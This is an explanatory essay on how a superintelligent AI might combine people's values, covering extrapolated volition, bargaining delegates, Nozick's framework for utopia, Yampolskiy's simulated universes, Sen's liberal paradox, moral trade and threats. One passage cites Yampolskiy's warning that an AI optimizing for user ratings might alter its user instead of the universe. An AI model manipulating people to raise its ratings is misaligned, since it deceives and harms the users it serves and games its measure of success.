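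The two methods give the same result only in special cases. Suppose Ada, Ben and Chen are asked what percentage of the reachable galaxies people should settle. After reflecting alone, Ada says 20, Ben says 90 and Chen says 40. The table compares these answers with two ways a discussion might go.

| | Ada | Ben | Chen | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each reflects alone | 20 | 90 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
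| Everyone moves halfway to the average | 35 | 70 | 45 | 50 | 45 |
| Ada and Chen move halfway to Ben | 55 | 90 | 65 | 70 | 65 |

When everyone influences everyone else equally, the average stays the same, so extrapolating people together rather than separately makes no difference to an AI that uses the average, but it can change the result for one that uses the median. If Ben is the most persuasive of the three, joint reflection shifts both the average and the median a long way towards him. That may be good if his arguments are sound, but if the others just find him charming, the AI has in effect given his preferences extra weight.

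Yudkowsky starts with the group out of caution. If the AI started with individuals, their separate volitions could not later change the rules for how people interact, so a mistake in those rules would be permanent. A group could still decide to let each person go their own way. Some volitions may also make little sense in isolation. A six-month-old baby does not wish to become an adult, so an AI that extrapolated only what is in the baby's mind might turn it into a very clever infant. Groups may also be easier to predict. An AI might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree to something without knowing what any particular person would say.

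### Whether better-informed people would agree

CEV is useful to the extent that reflection reduces disagreement. Some disagreements rest on errors of fact. If Ada opposes Stars only because she thinks the starships will explode, showing her that they are safe would bring her closer to Ben. People also reason badly from principles they share, and more thought should correct some of that. Yudkowsky also says that hatreds tend to cancel out while goodwill adds up. Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other want opposite things, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King both wished everyone well, so their wishes reinforce each other.

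Very capable AI could help greatly with this. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill set out the hopeful case before arguing against it. Each person could run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting the equivalent of millions of years, and AI advisers could find arguments that no human would have thought of. They quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compares even the most celebrated human philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs. On this view, moral disagreement may last only because people are so bad at moral reasoning.

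Against this, they argue that present agreement is shallower than it looks. Nearly everyone values health, wealth and freedom, but largely because these are useful for many different ends. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter will both want to cure malaria. Once such diseases are gone and technology can shape lives precisely, the person who values pleasure may favour undifferentiated bliss in which people hardly have preferences, while the person who values satisfied preferences may find that worthless. People also hide unusual views to avoid trouble. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president, under intense pressure from the US government, announced a revelation against the practice.

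Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reflection to walking. Two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten metres, but far apart after a hundred miles. On this view, people agree as much as they do because they have barely started to reflect. However, the comparison assumes that nothing draws the walkers towards the same place, and learning the facts would draw together people who disagree because some of them are mistaken. The comparison is persuasive only for disagreements that remain once people have the facts right.

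People could still disagree about many things after reflection. Two people might both become classical utilitarians and still disagree about which experiences are best and which sizes and types of brain produce them most efficiently. People who value both happiness and knowledge would have to agree on how to trade one against the other, and on the exact rate at which more of a good thing adds less value. Moorhouse and MacAskill call these choices free parameters. If there is no objective moral truth, they see no reason why people who start from different intuitions should set them all the same way. The method of reflection also has free parameters, such as how much weight to give a strong intuition relative to a simple theory, and how far one is willing to move from one's present views.

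An objective moral truth would make agreement in belief more likely, but people might not like what that truth turned out to be. Suppose someone buying a birthday present for their partner suspects that, after countless years of ethical reflection, they would see no special reason to favour their partner over a stranger. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that many people in this position would act on the view they would reach after reflection. The reasons for doing so might be as hard to explain to them as online privacy would be to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

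This part of Forethought's argument is about what people in power would actually choose, so it is a weaker objection to CEV. An AI that acts on extrapolated wishes doesn't need the present person to be moved by them. That person could still complain that it is obeying a stranger, which is why Yudkowsky gives less weight to results that depend on extrapolating further. The free parameters are a harder problem. Designers could vary the method until the volitions cohered. Yudkowsky would allow a small search, over how far to extrapolate and perhaps over two orderings of the steps, but more attempts would let designers pick the answer they liked. How much the lack of convergence matters also depends on what the designers want from CEV. Forethought asks whether people would agree closely enough to reach a near-best future, which takes much more agreement than deciding that nobody should starve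 or become paperclips.

### Delegates who want others harmed

If extrapolated people still disagree, they could bargain. Arbital cites the parliamentary model, which Bostrom proposed for people unsure which moral theory is right. In the version for CEV, each extrapolated person has a delegate who negotiates with the others over what the AI will do. A delegate can use most of its limited influence on the question its person cares about most. A small group that cares strongly about animals could then protect them, if most other people don't care much either way.

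As with the product rule, the result depends on what would happen without an agreement. In Bostrom's model, the delegates bargain as if each would have an equal chance of becoming dictator if they failed to agree. Thomas Cederborg objected that this rewards people who sincerely want others to suffer, and Yudkowsky accepts the objection in a note now on Arbital.

Suppose that 1% of people want everybody else to live in Hell. Everybody else values Heaven at 1, an empty future at 0 and Hell at −100. Without a deal, they face at best a 99% chance of Heaven and a 1% chance of Hell, which is worth

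0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

The other 99% would therefore do better to accept a deal worth 0, in which the 1% get every galaxy in return for not hurting anyone. If Hell were ten times worse, having no deal would be worth about −9, and the 99% would rationally accept a lot of suffering to avoid it. The people who want to harm them would also accept, if they preferred inflicting milder harm for certain to a 1% chance of inflicting Hell. This works without anyone bluffing, and people with crueller wishes get larger concessions.

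One reply is that such people are rare and that most of them would lose their hatred on reflection. That may be true, but if it is not, the harm would be enormous, and one person in a hundred was enough in the calculation above. Minds designed for the future may also be able to feel joy as intense as their worst suffering. If Hell were only as bad as Heaven is good, the value without a deal would be 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, and the 1% could extract very little. Nobody knows whether this will happen, and people with ordinary human minds would still be at risk.

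Changing the starting point of the negotiation would help more. If the delegates had to improve on the present state of the world instead of on a random dictatorship, the 1% would have no Hell to trade away. But this would favour people who are already comfortable, because the present state of the world would be everyone's fallback. If the designers let a majority decide instead, 51% of the delegates could do whatever they liked to the other 49%.

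Another remedy is to ignore some wishes. In *Combining individual preference utility functions*, Armstrong considers leaving out all preferences about other people. This would remove the wish to torture heretics, but also the wish that strangers have basic human rights. He then considers leaving out only preferences for other people's suffering, which he thinks delegates might well agree to, since people often care more about their own lives than about controlling others. The boundary isn't always clear, because wanting higher status than one's neighbour is hard to tell apart from wanting the neighbour to have lower status.

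Cederborg suggests that the AI should count a preference about Ada only if it expresses concern for her wellbeing or she would approve of counting it. He thinks the delegates' bargaining rules are only one symptom of a deeper problem, which is that people have almost no influence over which of billions of others' wishes about them the AI adopts. His rule would remove the threat of Hell in the example, but someone would still have to decide what counts as concern for wellbeing, because a fanatic who believes that pain saves souls may sincerely want Ada to suffer for her own good.

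In a 2023 note, Yudkowsky says the objection is more than enough reason not to start from a random dictatorship. He adds that anyone who couldn't reliably spot the flaw, possibly including himself, isn't reliably clever enough to implement CEV.

### Whose volition counts

An AI cannot settle whose views should count by asking humanity, because it would first have to decide whom to ask. Baum (2020) calls this the decision about standing and separates it from the decisions about how to measure people's views and how to combine them. He thinks society has no single collective ethical view to find, so designers have to make all three decisions.

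Yudkowsky starts with everyone alive today, including children and people who have never heard of AI. Arbital defends this group as the simplest one that includes everybody who could take part in the politics of the decision. If it would be right to count the dead or other animals, extrapolated humans can choose to add them later, whereas mistakenly including them at the start might be permanent. Animals' extrapolated wishes could also be very strange. If animals outvoted humans, they might choose a world where they ruled over other animals that suffered.

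But this defence would also justify extrapolating much smaller groups. A team of men could extrapolate only men and say that, if women ought to count, the men's wiser selves would surely include them. Arbital rejects the similar suggestion that a project should extrapolate only its own contributors, because everyone else could object, withdraw their support or fight over the result. Chickens can't do any of those things. The risk of opposition makes it prudent to include all living humans, but it gives no moral reason for leaving chickens out.

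How much this matters depends on how well humans would look after other creatures if they were better informed. Arbital expects that few people would gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligence can give them what they want, so even a small minority who strongly opposed it should be able to prevent it. The record so far is less encouraging. According to Forethought, factory farms did not exist in 1900, but by 2025 they were slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals a year. Digital minds could be in an even weaker position, since their makers could design them never to complain.

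Counting one more mind can change the outcome. When the AI added up the utilities of Ada, Ben and Chen, Garden won with 18 against 16 for Stars. Suppose a digital mind already exists and values Stars at 10 and the other two worlds at 0. Counting it raises Stars to 26, so Stars wins. But if every digital mind counts as much as a person, whoever owns the most computers can gain influence by running more copies of a mind that agrees with them. Designers would therefore also need a rule about copies. Counting future people would not settle the choice, because the inhabitants would mostly be glad that the AI had built their world, and equally glad whether that world was Stars or Garden.

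## A separate universe for each person

Every method so far ends with one world for everybody. If Ada could live in Garden, Ben in Stars and Chen in Bliss, the AI might not have to choose between the three worlds.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) lists dozens of people, including Buddha, Picasso, Elizabeth Taylor, the baseball player Yogi Berra and the reader's parents, and asks whether one kind of life is best for each of them. He invites the reader to describe a society that would suit them all, including whether it would be rural or urban, whether it would be luxurious or austere, whether people would marry, and how strictly they would raise their children. He finds it incredible that one set of answers could be best for everyone.

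People who need different lives might still share a community, such as a big city with both nightclubs and monasteries. Nozick therefore needs the stronger claim that the best lives differ too much for any single community to suit them all. His evidence is mostly the list itself, but some cases support him. Garden, for example, would not stay small and traditional if half its inhabitants started building starships.

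### Worlds that people may leave

Nozick asks what would happen if people could create worlds just by imagining them. You imagine a world and the people in it, and those people have the same power as you. Anyone who dislikes your world may leave for one they imagine, and the people in that world may do the same. A world is stable if none of its inhabitants can imagine another lasting world they would rather live in.

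Nobody can be a tyrant in a stable world, because the tyrant's subjects would leave and live together. Suppose Ada, Ben and Chen together produce 30 units of goods a year. Any two of them would produce 16 without the third, and each would produce very little alone. If Ada keeps 20, Ben and Chen have only 10 between them, so they leave and produce 16. She can keep at most 14, which is the amount she adds to what the other two would produce without her.

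Nozick argues, by analogy with competitive markets, that everyone in a stable world would be paid what their presence adds. That is impossible in the example, because three shares of 14 units come to 42 and there are only 30. An equal split of 10 each is still stable. But if any two of the three people could produce 24 units on their own, no division would be stable, because each pair would need at least 24 to stay, which requires 36 in total. Nozick admits that he has not shown that stable worlds must exist. In his own example, a community of n people produces n² units of utility and shares them equally, so each member gets n. People then keep leaving for larger communities, much as the endless series of better worlds had no best one.

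Nozick also has to restrict what people may imagine. Otherwise you could fill your world with people whose greatest wish was to be your slaves, and they would never leave. He forbids designing people who, as far as you know, are bound to want to live in your world more than in any other, whether by definition or because of the upbringing you gave them. Even then, a stable world can be bad if everybody in it accepts the same atrocious principle.

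Bader's *The framework for utopia* points out that the test considers only the preferences of people who exist at the time. A ruler could pass it by brainwashing or killing everyone who was dissatisfied. Philosophical Disquisitions' *What is Utopia?* (2016) gives a milder case: a mother who failed to become a dancer drills the ambition into her child. The test could require preferences to be authentic, but there is no agreed way to tell the child's ambition from one she would have formed anyway.

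### Communities in one country

Real people cannot create ideal neighbours. The nearest real equivalent, which Nozick calls the framework, is a society of many communities that people may found, join and leave. A central authority stops communities from invading one another and protects each person's right to leave. Nozick identifies this authority with the minimal state, whose only functions are to protect people from violence, theft and fraud and to enforce contracts.

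The communities can be as strict as their members like. A communist village may ban private income. The Fraser Institute's *A Framework for Utopia* gives the example of the Amish, who choose to live without electricity.

Nozick thinks the framework would be useful even if one society were best for everyone, because people would still have to find out which. He imagines cavemen designing the best possible society for all time, and asks whether our reasons for smiling at them also apply to us. In the framework, people try out communities, leave the bad ones and copy the good ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he later used Israel as a test of how many people would choose socialism if they had a reasonable alternative. In the 1970s, about 6% of adults there lived in kibbutzim, which are communal settlements. That figure depends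 on what those settlements were like and how hard it was to move, so it is weak evidence about socialism in general.

The difficulty of moving is a problem for the whole framework. Nozick concedes that "If you don't like it here, leave" is a weaker reply than "don't join", because someone may have spent decades making friends in a place before it changes. He suggests that people who join a community sign a contract that entitles them to compensation if its rules change. Bader argues that a community isn't ideal for its members if they stay only because leaving is expensive. A larger state that paid people's moving costs might therefore serve Nozick's purpose better than a minimal one.

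Free movement also makes some communities hard to sustain. In *Robert Nozick, Libertarianism, And Utopia*, Wolff discusses the philosopher Peter Singer's question of whether a community that shares its wealth could survive if its rich members left. Suppose two people who earn 100 each and eight who earn 25 each share everything equally, so that everyone gets 40. If the two high earners leave, the others drop to 25, and outsiders who earn less than that will still want to join. The community can fail even if all eight remaining members think it is the best kind.

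Children never chose their community or signed a contract with it. Nozick says somebody must ensure they learn about the alternatives, but he recognises that their parents may not want them to hear about a community of great sexual freedom a hundred miles away. A young adult who wants to leave may also owe something to the neighbours who paid for their education. He raises these problems without solving them.

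### Yampolskiy's simulated universes

Yampolskiy proposes giving each person an individual simulated universe, which an AI would keep adjusting to fit that person's extrapolated preferences. He intends this to avoid the second of his three steps, in which designers must merge everyone's values. If an AI could simulate whole universes, moving between them might take almost no effort, and nobody would need to find enough like-minded neighbours.

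People could live in such a universe in two ways. They could keep their biological bodies, which robots would look after while the simulation supplied everything they saw and felt. Alternatively, a computer could run a complete emulation of each person. Emulations would be easier to back up and upgrade, but Yampolskiy thinks biological people would be more likely to remain the same individuals. He also suggests making emulations of one person at several ages and giving each its own universe.

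Almost anything would be possible inside each universe. A user could be a king, a slave or a villain, or face dangers that grew with their skill, like the levels of a video game. They could also undo experiences they regretted. If Chen ranked two universes equally, he could live in one and then the other, so ties would hardly matter.

If the AI did not yet understand its user well, the user might have to spell out their wishes. Yampolskiy quotes a request for immortality written by the Open-Source Wish Project, which tried to phrase common wishes safely. The request specifies how much faster than average the body must heal and which international standard defines a year, but Yampolskiy still thinks it could go wrong.

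Users could visit one another's universes and pick up new values, and their own universes would change to match. They could also live together if they agreed on values acceptable to all, though the shared universe would not fit any of them perfectly. If Chen moved into Ada's Garden, for instance, he would give up 2 points of utility in return for her company. Yampolskiy therefore wants people who share a universe to have a "divorce" option.

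Another advantage, Yampolskiy claims, is that if one person's AI failed, the damage would stay inside one universe. But he expects a superintelligent AI to act as the "operating system" for base reality, the physical world that contains the computers. It would divide resources among the universes and protect them, so if it failed, everyone could suffer. He lists this AI among the plan's unsolved problems. Another is that people with extreme preferences might sabotage other universes or base reality. He also wants research on how living in a "fake" world affects people, even when they cannot tell that it is fake.

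It is also difficult to measure how well a universe serves its user. The AI could ask users while they are inside, show them recordings of themselves from outside, or let them try other universes first. Yampolskiy warns that such measures are easy to abuse. An AI optimizing for high ratings might change its user instead of the universe, and he simply assumes that a well-aligned AI would not.

He thinks users should probably forget that they are in a simulation, so that they don't start to feel that nothing outside their own minds is real. But someone who has forgotten can't ask to visit another universe or to leave their own, which is a further problem that he does not discuss. Their universe would pass Nozick's test only as a closed community does when it hides the outside world from its members. The AI would have to remind people from time to time that they are in a simulation and ask whether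 they wanted to stay.

### What people want for one another

Ada, Ben and Chen's utilities are for worlds in which everyone lives in the same place. They have not yet ranked a world in which each of them lives somewhere different, so separate universes might not give each of them a utility of 10.

Suppose each person cares partly about where they live and partly about where the other two live, and scores each place with the same numbers as before. Ada gives Stars 6 and Bliss 0, so her average score for where Ben and Chen live is 3. If she gives her own life half the weight, separate universes are worth

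0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 3 = 6.5

to her. The table repeats the calculation for other weights.

| Weight on one's own life | Ada | Ben | Chen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| 75% | 8.3 | 7.9 | 8.5 | 24.6 |
| 50% | 6.5 | 5.8 | 7 | 19.3 |
| 25% | 4.8 | 3.6 | 5.5 | 13.9 |

Garden for everyone has a total of 18, so an AI that adds up utilities would choose separate universes unless people cared mostly about one another's lives. Winning a majority vote is harder for separate universes. At 50%, they lose to Garden for everyone by 2 to 1, because Ada and Chen both prefer it. At 75%, Chen prefers separate universes, and they beat each of the other three worlds. This would end the majority cycle, but only because all three people care mostly about their own lives.

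Nozick distinguishes three kinds of utopian. Existential utopians want their ideal community to exist for those who choose it. Missionary utopians hope to persuade everyone to join, and imperialistic utopians are willing to use force. Under Nozick's framework, imperialists can have their own community but can't force others to live in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a reason for stopping them that doesn't rely on a moral right to liberty: nobody knows enough about the best society to be justified in ending everyone else's experiments.

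Bader gives a more formal reason. People can all get what they want for their own communities at once, but not what they want for everybody else's. He concludes that a utopia that is best for everyone can guarantee only people's wishes about their own communities. He is right about what the AI can promise, but wishes about other people may still deserve weight. If Ada wants to keep Chen out of Bliss because she thinks he will waste his life there, she may be mistaken, but she isn't trying to rule him.

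### Two people and a book

Sen (1970) proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* that letting people decide private matters for themselves can conflict with the Pareto condition. His example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. Prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would enjoy the book, but in the version quoted in Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009), he wants even more to corrupt Prude.

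| Outcome | Prude's ranking | Lewd's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads it | 1st | 3rd |
| Prude reads it | 2nd | 1st |
| Lewd reads it | 3rd | 2nd |

A liberal would let each of them decide what he reads. Prude would rather nobody read the book than read it himself, so the rule must rank "nobody" above "Prude". Lewd would rather read it than have nobody read it, so the rule must rank "Lewd" above "nobody". But both men prefer Prude reading the book to Lewd reading it, so by the Pareto condition the rule must rank "Prude" above "Lewd". As Econlib explains, the resulting ranking is circular.

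Sen's proof applies to every rule that works for all combinations of preference orderings, satisfies the Pareto condition and lets at least two people each decide between one pair of worlds. That decision can be as minor as whether to sleep on one's back or belly. Mapping Ignorance reports that the philosopher Hun Chung has extended the result to people who describe the same events in different ways.

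Separate universes do not remove the conflict. If Prude and Lewd each have their own universe and copy of the book, Lewd will read his and Prude won't, but both would prefer that Prude read the book and Lewd didn't.

One reply is that they could sign a contract in which Prude agrees to read the book if Lewd leaves it alone. Both would prefer this to having no contract, and neither has to sign. Allan Gibbard argued in 1974 that people should be able to waive their rights in such cases. But Prude doesn't want to read the book, so he has a reason to sign and then only pretend to read it. Lewd might also read his own copy in secret. The AI could enforce the contract only by watching what each of them read in private, which is the kind of interference the liberal wanted to prevent.

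Another reply is to disregard meddlesome preferences. If the AI counts only preferences about one's own reading, it counts Prude's preference not to read and Lewd's preference to read, but no longer counts their shared preference that Prude read instead of Lewd. Sen later developed a gentler version. Prude may dislike Lewd's reading but not want that dislike to count, because he thinks Lewd's reading is none of his business. The AI could then apply the Pareto condition only to the preferences that people want it to count.

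The second reply seems better for Prude and Lewd, since it requires no surveillance. But if the AI ignores every wish about other people, it ignores the kind ones too, as Armstrong noted. Sen's version avoids this, but it doesn't address people who insist that their meddling should count.

Gibbard also showed that people's private rights can conflict even without the Pareto condition. Suppose Ada wants the sky in her universe to be the same colour as Ben's, and Ben wants his to be different from hers. Each can choose blue or green. Whatever the two colours are, either Ada or Ben would want to change their own. So the AI can't satisfy both of them, even though it can give each complete control over their own sky.

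Yampolskiy describes his plan as strictly superior for everyone except people who want others to be served less well by their own universes. He may have sadists in mind, but the exception also covers Prude, who wants Lewd to go without a book that Lewd would enjoy, and Ada, if she wants to keep Chen out of Bliss. Some people outside the exception could lose too. Suppose Ben wants Ada's company, but she prefers to be alone. He doesn't want her universe to serve her less well, and would be delighted if she changed her mind. In an ordinary world they might have met by chance and become friends, but in separate universes she never has to see him, so he could lose that chance.

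### Whether simulated company is enough

The AI could give Ben a simulated Ada who enjoyed his company, and it could let Prude believe that Lewd had thrown the book away. Neither would notice the difference. Nozick used his best-known thought experiment, the experience machine, to ask whether someone in their position would be missing anything. You float in a tank while scientists stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend, and you believe that everything is real. Every two years you come out briefly to choose your next experiences from a large library.

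Nozick thinks we would refuse to plug into the experience machine, and that our refusal shows something matters to us besides how our lives feel from the inside. He says we want to do things, not just experience doing them. We also want to be a certain kind of person, and he says someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor cowardly. Finally, we want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made. He then imagines a transformation machine that would give us whatever character we wanted. He thinks we still wouldn't use it and then plug in, so character can't be all that is missing.

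Some of this does not apply to Yampolskiy's universes. Nozick's machine plays experiences the user chose in advance, while a simulated universe responds to what its user does. If Chen proves a theorem there, he has really proved it, and if he faces what he believes is a real danger, he can be brave. Two people who share a universe can be real friends. But Nozick's point about contact with reality still applies, and so does the worry about company if Ben's only friend is a program that feels nothing.

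Experiments support Nozick's prediction but not necessarily his explanation. When the philosopher Dan Weijers put a version of the original question to students, a large majority refused to plug in. Felipe De Brigard reversed the question in a 2010 study, asking students to imagine learning that their present lives were the simulation. About half wanted to leave. When the description added that their real selves were in prison, most chose to stay. If contact with reality mattered more to them than anything else, far more should have wanted to leave. Many people may prefer the life they already have.

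This makes it hard for an AI to rely on consent. If it asks Ada before she enters a simulated universe, she may well refuse, but if it puts her there first and asks a year later, she may want to stay. Extrapolating her preferences doesn't obviously help, because spending a year in the simulation would also make her better informed about it.

### Inhabitants who can suffer

Yampolskiy describes the other inhabitants of a simulated universe as philosophical zombies or non-playing characters. A philosophical zombie is a hypothetical being that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences, and non-playing characters are the computer-controlled characters in a video game. Ben can play the villain without hurting anybody if the inhabitants really are like this, but if they can suffer, he may be torturing them where nobody outside can hear.

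Nobody yet knows whether a simulated person could have experiences. Making Ada's neighbours more convincing may require the computer to reproduce more of what goes on in a human mind, which makes it harder to be sure that they feel nothing. The copies of a user at different ages are more worrying, because if an emulation of Ada is conscious enough to enjoy her own universe, an emulation of her at twenty presumably is too.

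Conscious neighbours would also have their own preferences. Suppose Ada's village has 100 of them and each is entitled to a universe with a village of 100 more. The second round creates 10,000 people, the third a million and the sixth a trillion. Yampolskiy cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that our supercluster of galaxies has enough energy for trillions of simulated universes, so a few users like Ada would use them all up. The AI could stop the growth by having the villagers share a universe, but then they would disagree about how to live, as people in an ordinary society do.

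The AI might instead design villagers who wanted nothing more than to live with Ada. Nozick rules this out in his model, because otherwise a tyrant could imagine willing slaves. Elsewhere in the book he asks whether it would be all right to breed "natural slaves" contented with their lot. Someone who thinks that only satisfied preferences matter would find it hard to say what was wrong with designing such villagers, since they would never want to leave. But their satisfaction would not show that the AI had treated them well, because the AI chose what would satisfy them.

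### Decisions that nobody can make alone

Someone must therefore decide which simulated beings count as people and inspect private universes to see how their owners treat them. Ada and Ben can't each use their own standard, because Ben's standard might permit what Ada considers murder. They would also need a common rule for children. If Ada has a daughter in Garden, the AI could move the girl to a universe of her own when she grows up, but by then her upbringing will have shaped what she wants.

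Another common decision is whether people may give up the right to leave. Nozick thinks a free system would let people sell themselves into slavery, though he notes that other writers disagree. Bader points out that this fits badly with Nozick's model, in which a world stops being ideal for someone as soon as they would rather be elsewhere, even if they once agreed to stay. Chen might ask the AI to lock him into Bliss forever in case he loses his nerve. If the AI agrees, he can't get out when he changes his mind, and if it refuses, he doesn't get the universe he asked for.

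Bader grants that every such framework imposes its ideals on people who would have preferred a different one. So even with separate universes, the AI that runs base reality still needs a single target, though each user can largely ignore it. Some people may not want a simulated universe at all. If Ada insists on growing vegetables in real soil, she needs a piece of the Earth. Ben needs matter and energy to run Stars, and the more he gets, the less there is for everyone else.

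## Dividing the universe and trading

If Ada's vegetable garden and Ben's starships compete for the same matter and energy, the AI could give each of them a share and let them trade. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes how well this might turn out. Suppose most people would be content with the common-sense utopia, while a smaller group are total utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible. The majority gets the Milky Way for its utopia, and the utilitarians get every other galaxy within reach. Both groups end up with nearly everything they wanted, because the utilitarians give up only one galaxy out of roughly 20 billion and the majority had little use for the rest.

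The utilitarians could get this even if they started with a small share. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare them to a multimillionaire who longs to own every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait on it. He has only a tiny part of the world's wealth, but he can buy most of the coins because nearly everyone who owns one would rather have his money.

The example depends on the majority not minding what happens in other galaxies. If some of them want distant space left untouched, or can't bear the thought of Bliss anywhere, they lose a great deal from the division.

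### Moral trade

*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in people's moral views. In its main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about farm animals, and Paul gives 10% of his income to fight poverty. Paul doesn't think animals matter, but he agrees to stop eating meat if Victoria gives 1% of her income to the poor. Each makes a small sacrifice and gets something they consider much more important.

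People can trade even when they are on opposite sides of an issue. Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity, and her colleague Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. Their donations would roughly cancel out, so they agree to send both to Oxfam, which they both like. The deal can still make sense if they disagree about how effective the two gun charities are. If Rebecca thinks her charity is twice as effective as his, she values the two opposing donations together as much as a single $500 donation to hers. She should still accept the deal if she thinks a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to her own charity, because Oxfam would get $2,000.

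A moral trade needs an outcome that both sides prefer to what would happen without a deal. Sometimes no such outcome is available at first. Two people might achieve more by working together on a Sunday, yet each might rather work alone than join the other's project. Ord suggests that they alternate weekly between the projects, toss a coin, or have one compensate the other by redirecting some donations.

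They also need two kinds of trust. Victoria has to know that Paul has given up meat and that he wouldn't have done so anyway. Ord calls the first factual trust and the second counterfactual trust. Checks and penalties help with factual trust, but no contract can establish counterfactual trust, and Paul himself may not know whether he would have given up meat anyway.

Forethought expects superintelligent AI to make contracts unbreakable and negotiation very easy. The forum post *On Owning Galaxies* objects that a vastly superhuman AI could find a legally binding way to make people sign away all their property. Ada would therefore need a negotiator that was loyal to her and as capable as everyone else's.

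A trade may not be good for people outside it. For example, Ada and Ben might agree to a trade that Chen finds appalling. Ord thinks these losses to outsiders are unlikely to outweigh the gains from trade if people of all views take part.

### What a third of the universe is worth

Suppose the AI gives Ada, Ben and Chen a third of all resources each, and each cares only about what happens with their own share. The alternative is a draw in which the winner gets everything. The draw gives each a one-in-three chance of everything, which is worth 33% of the maximum.

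The value of a guaranteed third of the resources depends on how value grows with resources. If value grows in proportion, a third of the resources yields a third of the value. If it grows with the square root, a third yields √(1/3) of the value, or about 58%.

| How value grows with resources | A third for certain | A one-in-three chance of everything |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches its maximum at one galaxy | 100% | 33% |
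| With the square root | 58% | 33% |
| In proportion | 33% | 33% |
| With the square | 11% | 33% |

Division is therefore better than the draw for anyone who values each extra galaxy less than the last. Someone who values every galaxy equally has no reason to prefer either, and the draw is better for someone who values each extra galaxy more than the last. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, gives the example of someone who thinks a happy brain's value grows with the square of its size, and who would therefore rather gamble on getting enough matter for one gigantic brain. He thinks such people are rare.

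The three may also differ in how they value a share of the universe. Suppose value grows with the square root of the share for Ada and Chen but in proportion to the share for Ben. Ada and Chen would each find a ninth of the universe as good as the draw, because √(1/9) = 1/3. If Ada and Chen take a sixth each and Ben takes the remaining two thirds, Ada and Chen get 41% of their maximum value and Ben gets 67%, so all three do better than in the draw. Ada and Chen would do better still with equal thirds, but that would leave Ben at 33%. Dividing the universe can therefore benefit all three, but the arithmetic doesn't determine who should get the gain.

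### Compromise instead of a fight

Tomasik considers a different kind of lottery, a race in which whoever first controls a very powerful AI imposes their values on everyone. He imagines it being run between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering of wild animals even if that means eliminating most habitats. Each side has a 50% chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so the race has an expected value of 50 for each side.

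The welfarists could instead offer to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that large animals don't depend on. They would keep some of every species and add lifelike robots that feel no pain. If the ecologists find this about 60% as good as winning, both sides get 60 for certain. Both gain because they care most about different parts of nature.

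When the sides are unequal, Tomasik thinks the terms have to reflect each side's chance of winning. He works through a case in which the ecologists have an 80% chance and the best compromises lie on the curve

ecologists' value = 100 − (welfarists' value)² / 100.

Nash's product rule, applied to what each side gains over fighting, then gives about 88 to the ecologists and 34 to the welfarists, compared with 80 and 20 if they had fought. Tomasik calls this principle "might makes right" and doesn't like it, but he sees no way to avoid it.

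His argument gives rivals a good reason not to race. It gives much less guidance to designers who already control the AI and want to be fair, because the welfarists' wishes matter just as much even if they would probably lose a fight. Rivals also don't always take the better deal. Tomasik notes that two evenly matched bull seals could split a harem of 100 cows without injury, but they fight. He considers one possible explanation, that each side has its own estimate of who would win.

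The size of the universe also limits when people can bargain. Our supercluster of galaxies is 110 million light-years across, so representatives from its edge would need 55 million years to reach a parliament at the centre, and their decisions would take just as long to travel back. Tomasik concludes that the easiest time to divide everything is before the first probes leave. The division would then have to hold in places that no police force could reach in time. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* discusses a proposal to put a superintelligent AI on each probe to stop its colony from seizing other people's resources.

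### Goods that serve two views at once

Two groups can also use the same resources to serve both their aims. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, hedonists care only about bliss, and another group cares mainly about wisdom. If they split the universe, each gets half of what it wants. If they instead fill all of it with people who are both very blissful and very wise, and each group finds this 90% as good as its own ideal, each gets 90% of what it wants. Moorhouse and MacAskill call such views resource-compatible and the shared product a hybrid good.

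Similar views can be less compatible than very different ones. Annie and Bob both think worship matters most, but they worship different gods, and nobody can devote one act of worship exclusively to each. Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment, could let Annie build temples where they do no damage in return for Annie's help protecting forests. Moorhouse and MacAskill borrow the phrase "narcissism of small differences" for cases like Annie and Bob's. Two hedonists who disagree about which experience is best could have the same problem.

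### Threats

Ord notes that moral trade can reward bad behaviour. Someone who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat, hoping Victoria will pay him to stop. Ord doesn't expect this to make things worse overall, because people would stop offering such deals if it did.

That answer is less reassuring if people can commit to threats in advance. Suppose Alice wants Bob's galaxies and knows that he cares about animals. She commits to mistreating vast numbers of them unless he hands the galaxies over. Unlike the people who wanted everybody else to live in Hell, Alice doesn't have to want anyone to suffer. Whether Bob gives in or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

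A few such threats could ruin an otherwise excellent future. In a hypothetical example from a footnote in Forethought's essay, people spend 1% of all resources on carrying out threats. If the other 99% produces good things, and bad things count as much as good ones, the total is 99 − 1 = 98. If bad things count a hundred times as much, the total is 99 − 100 = −1, which is worse than an empty universe. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carries a threat out.

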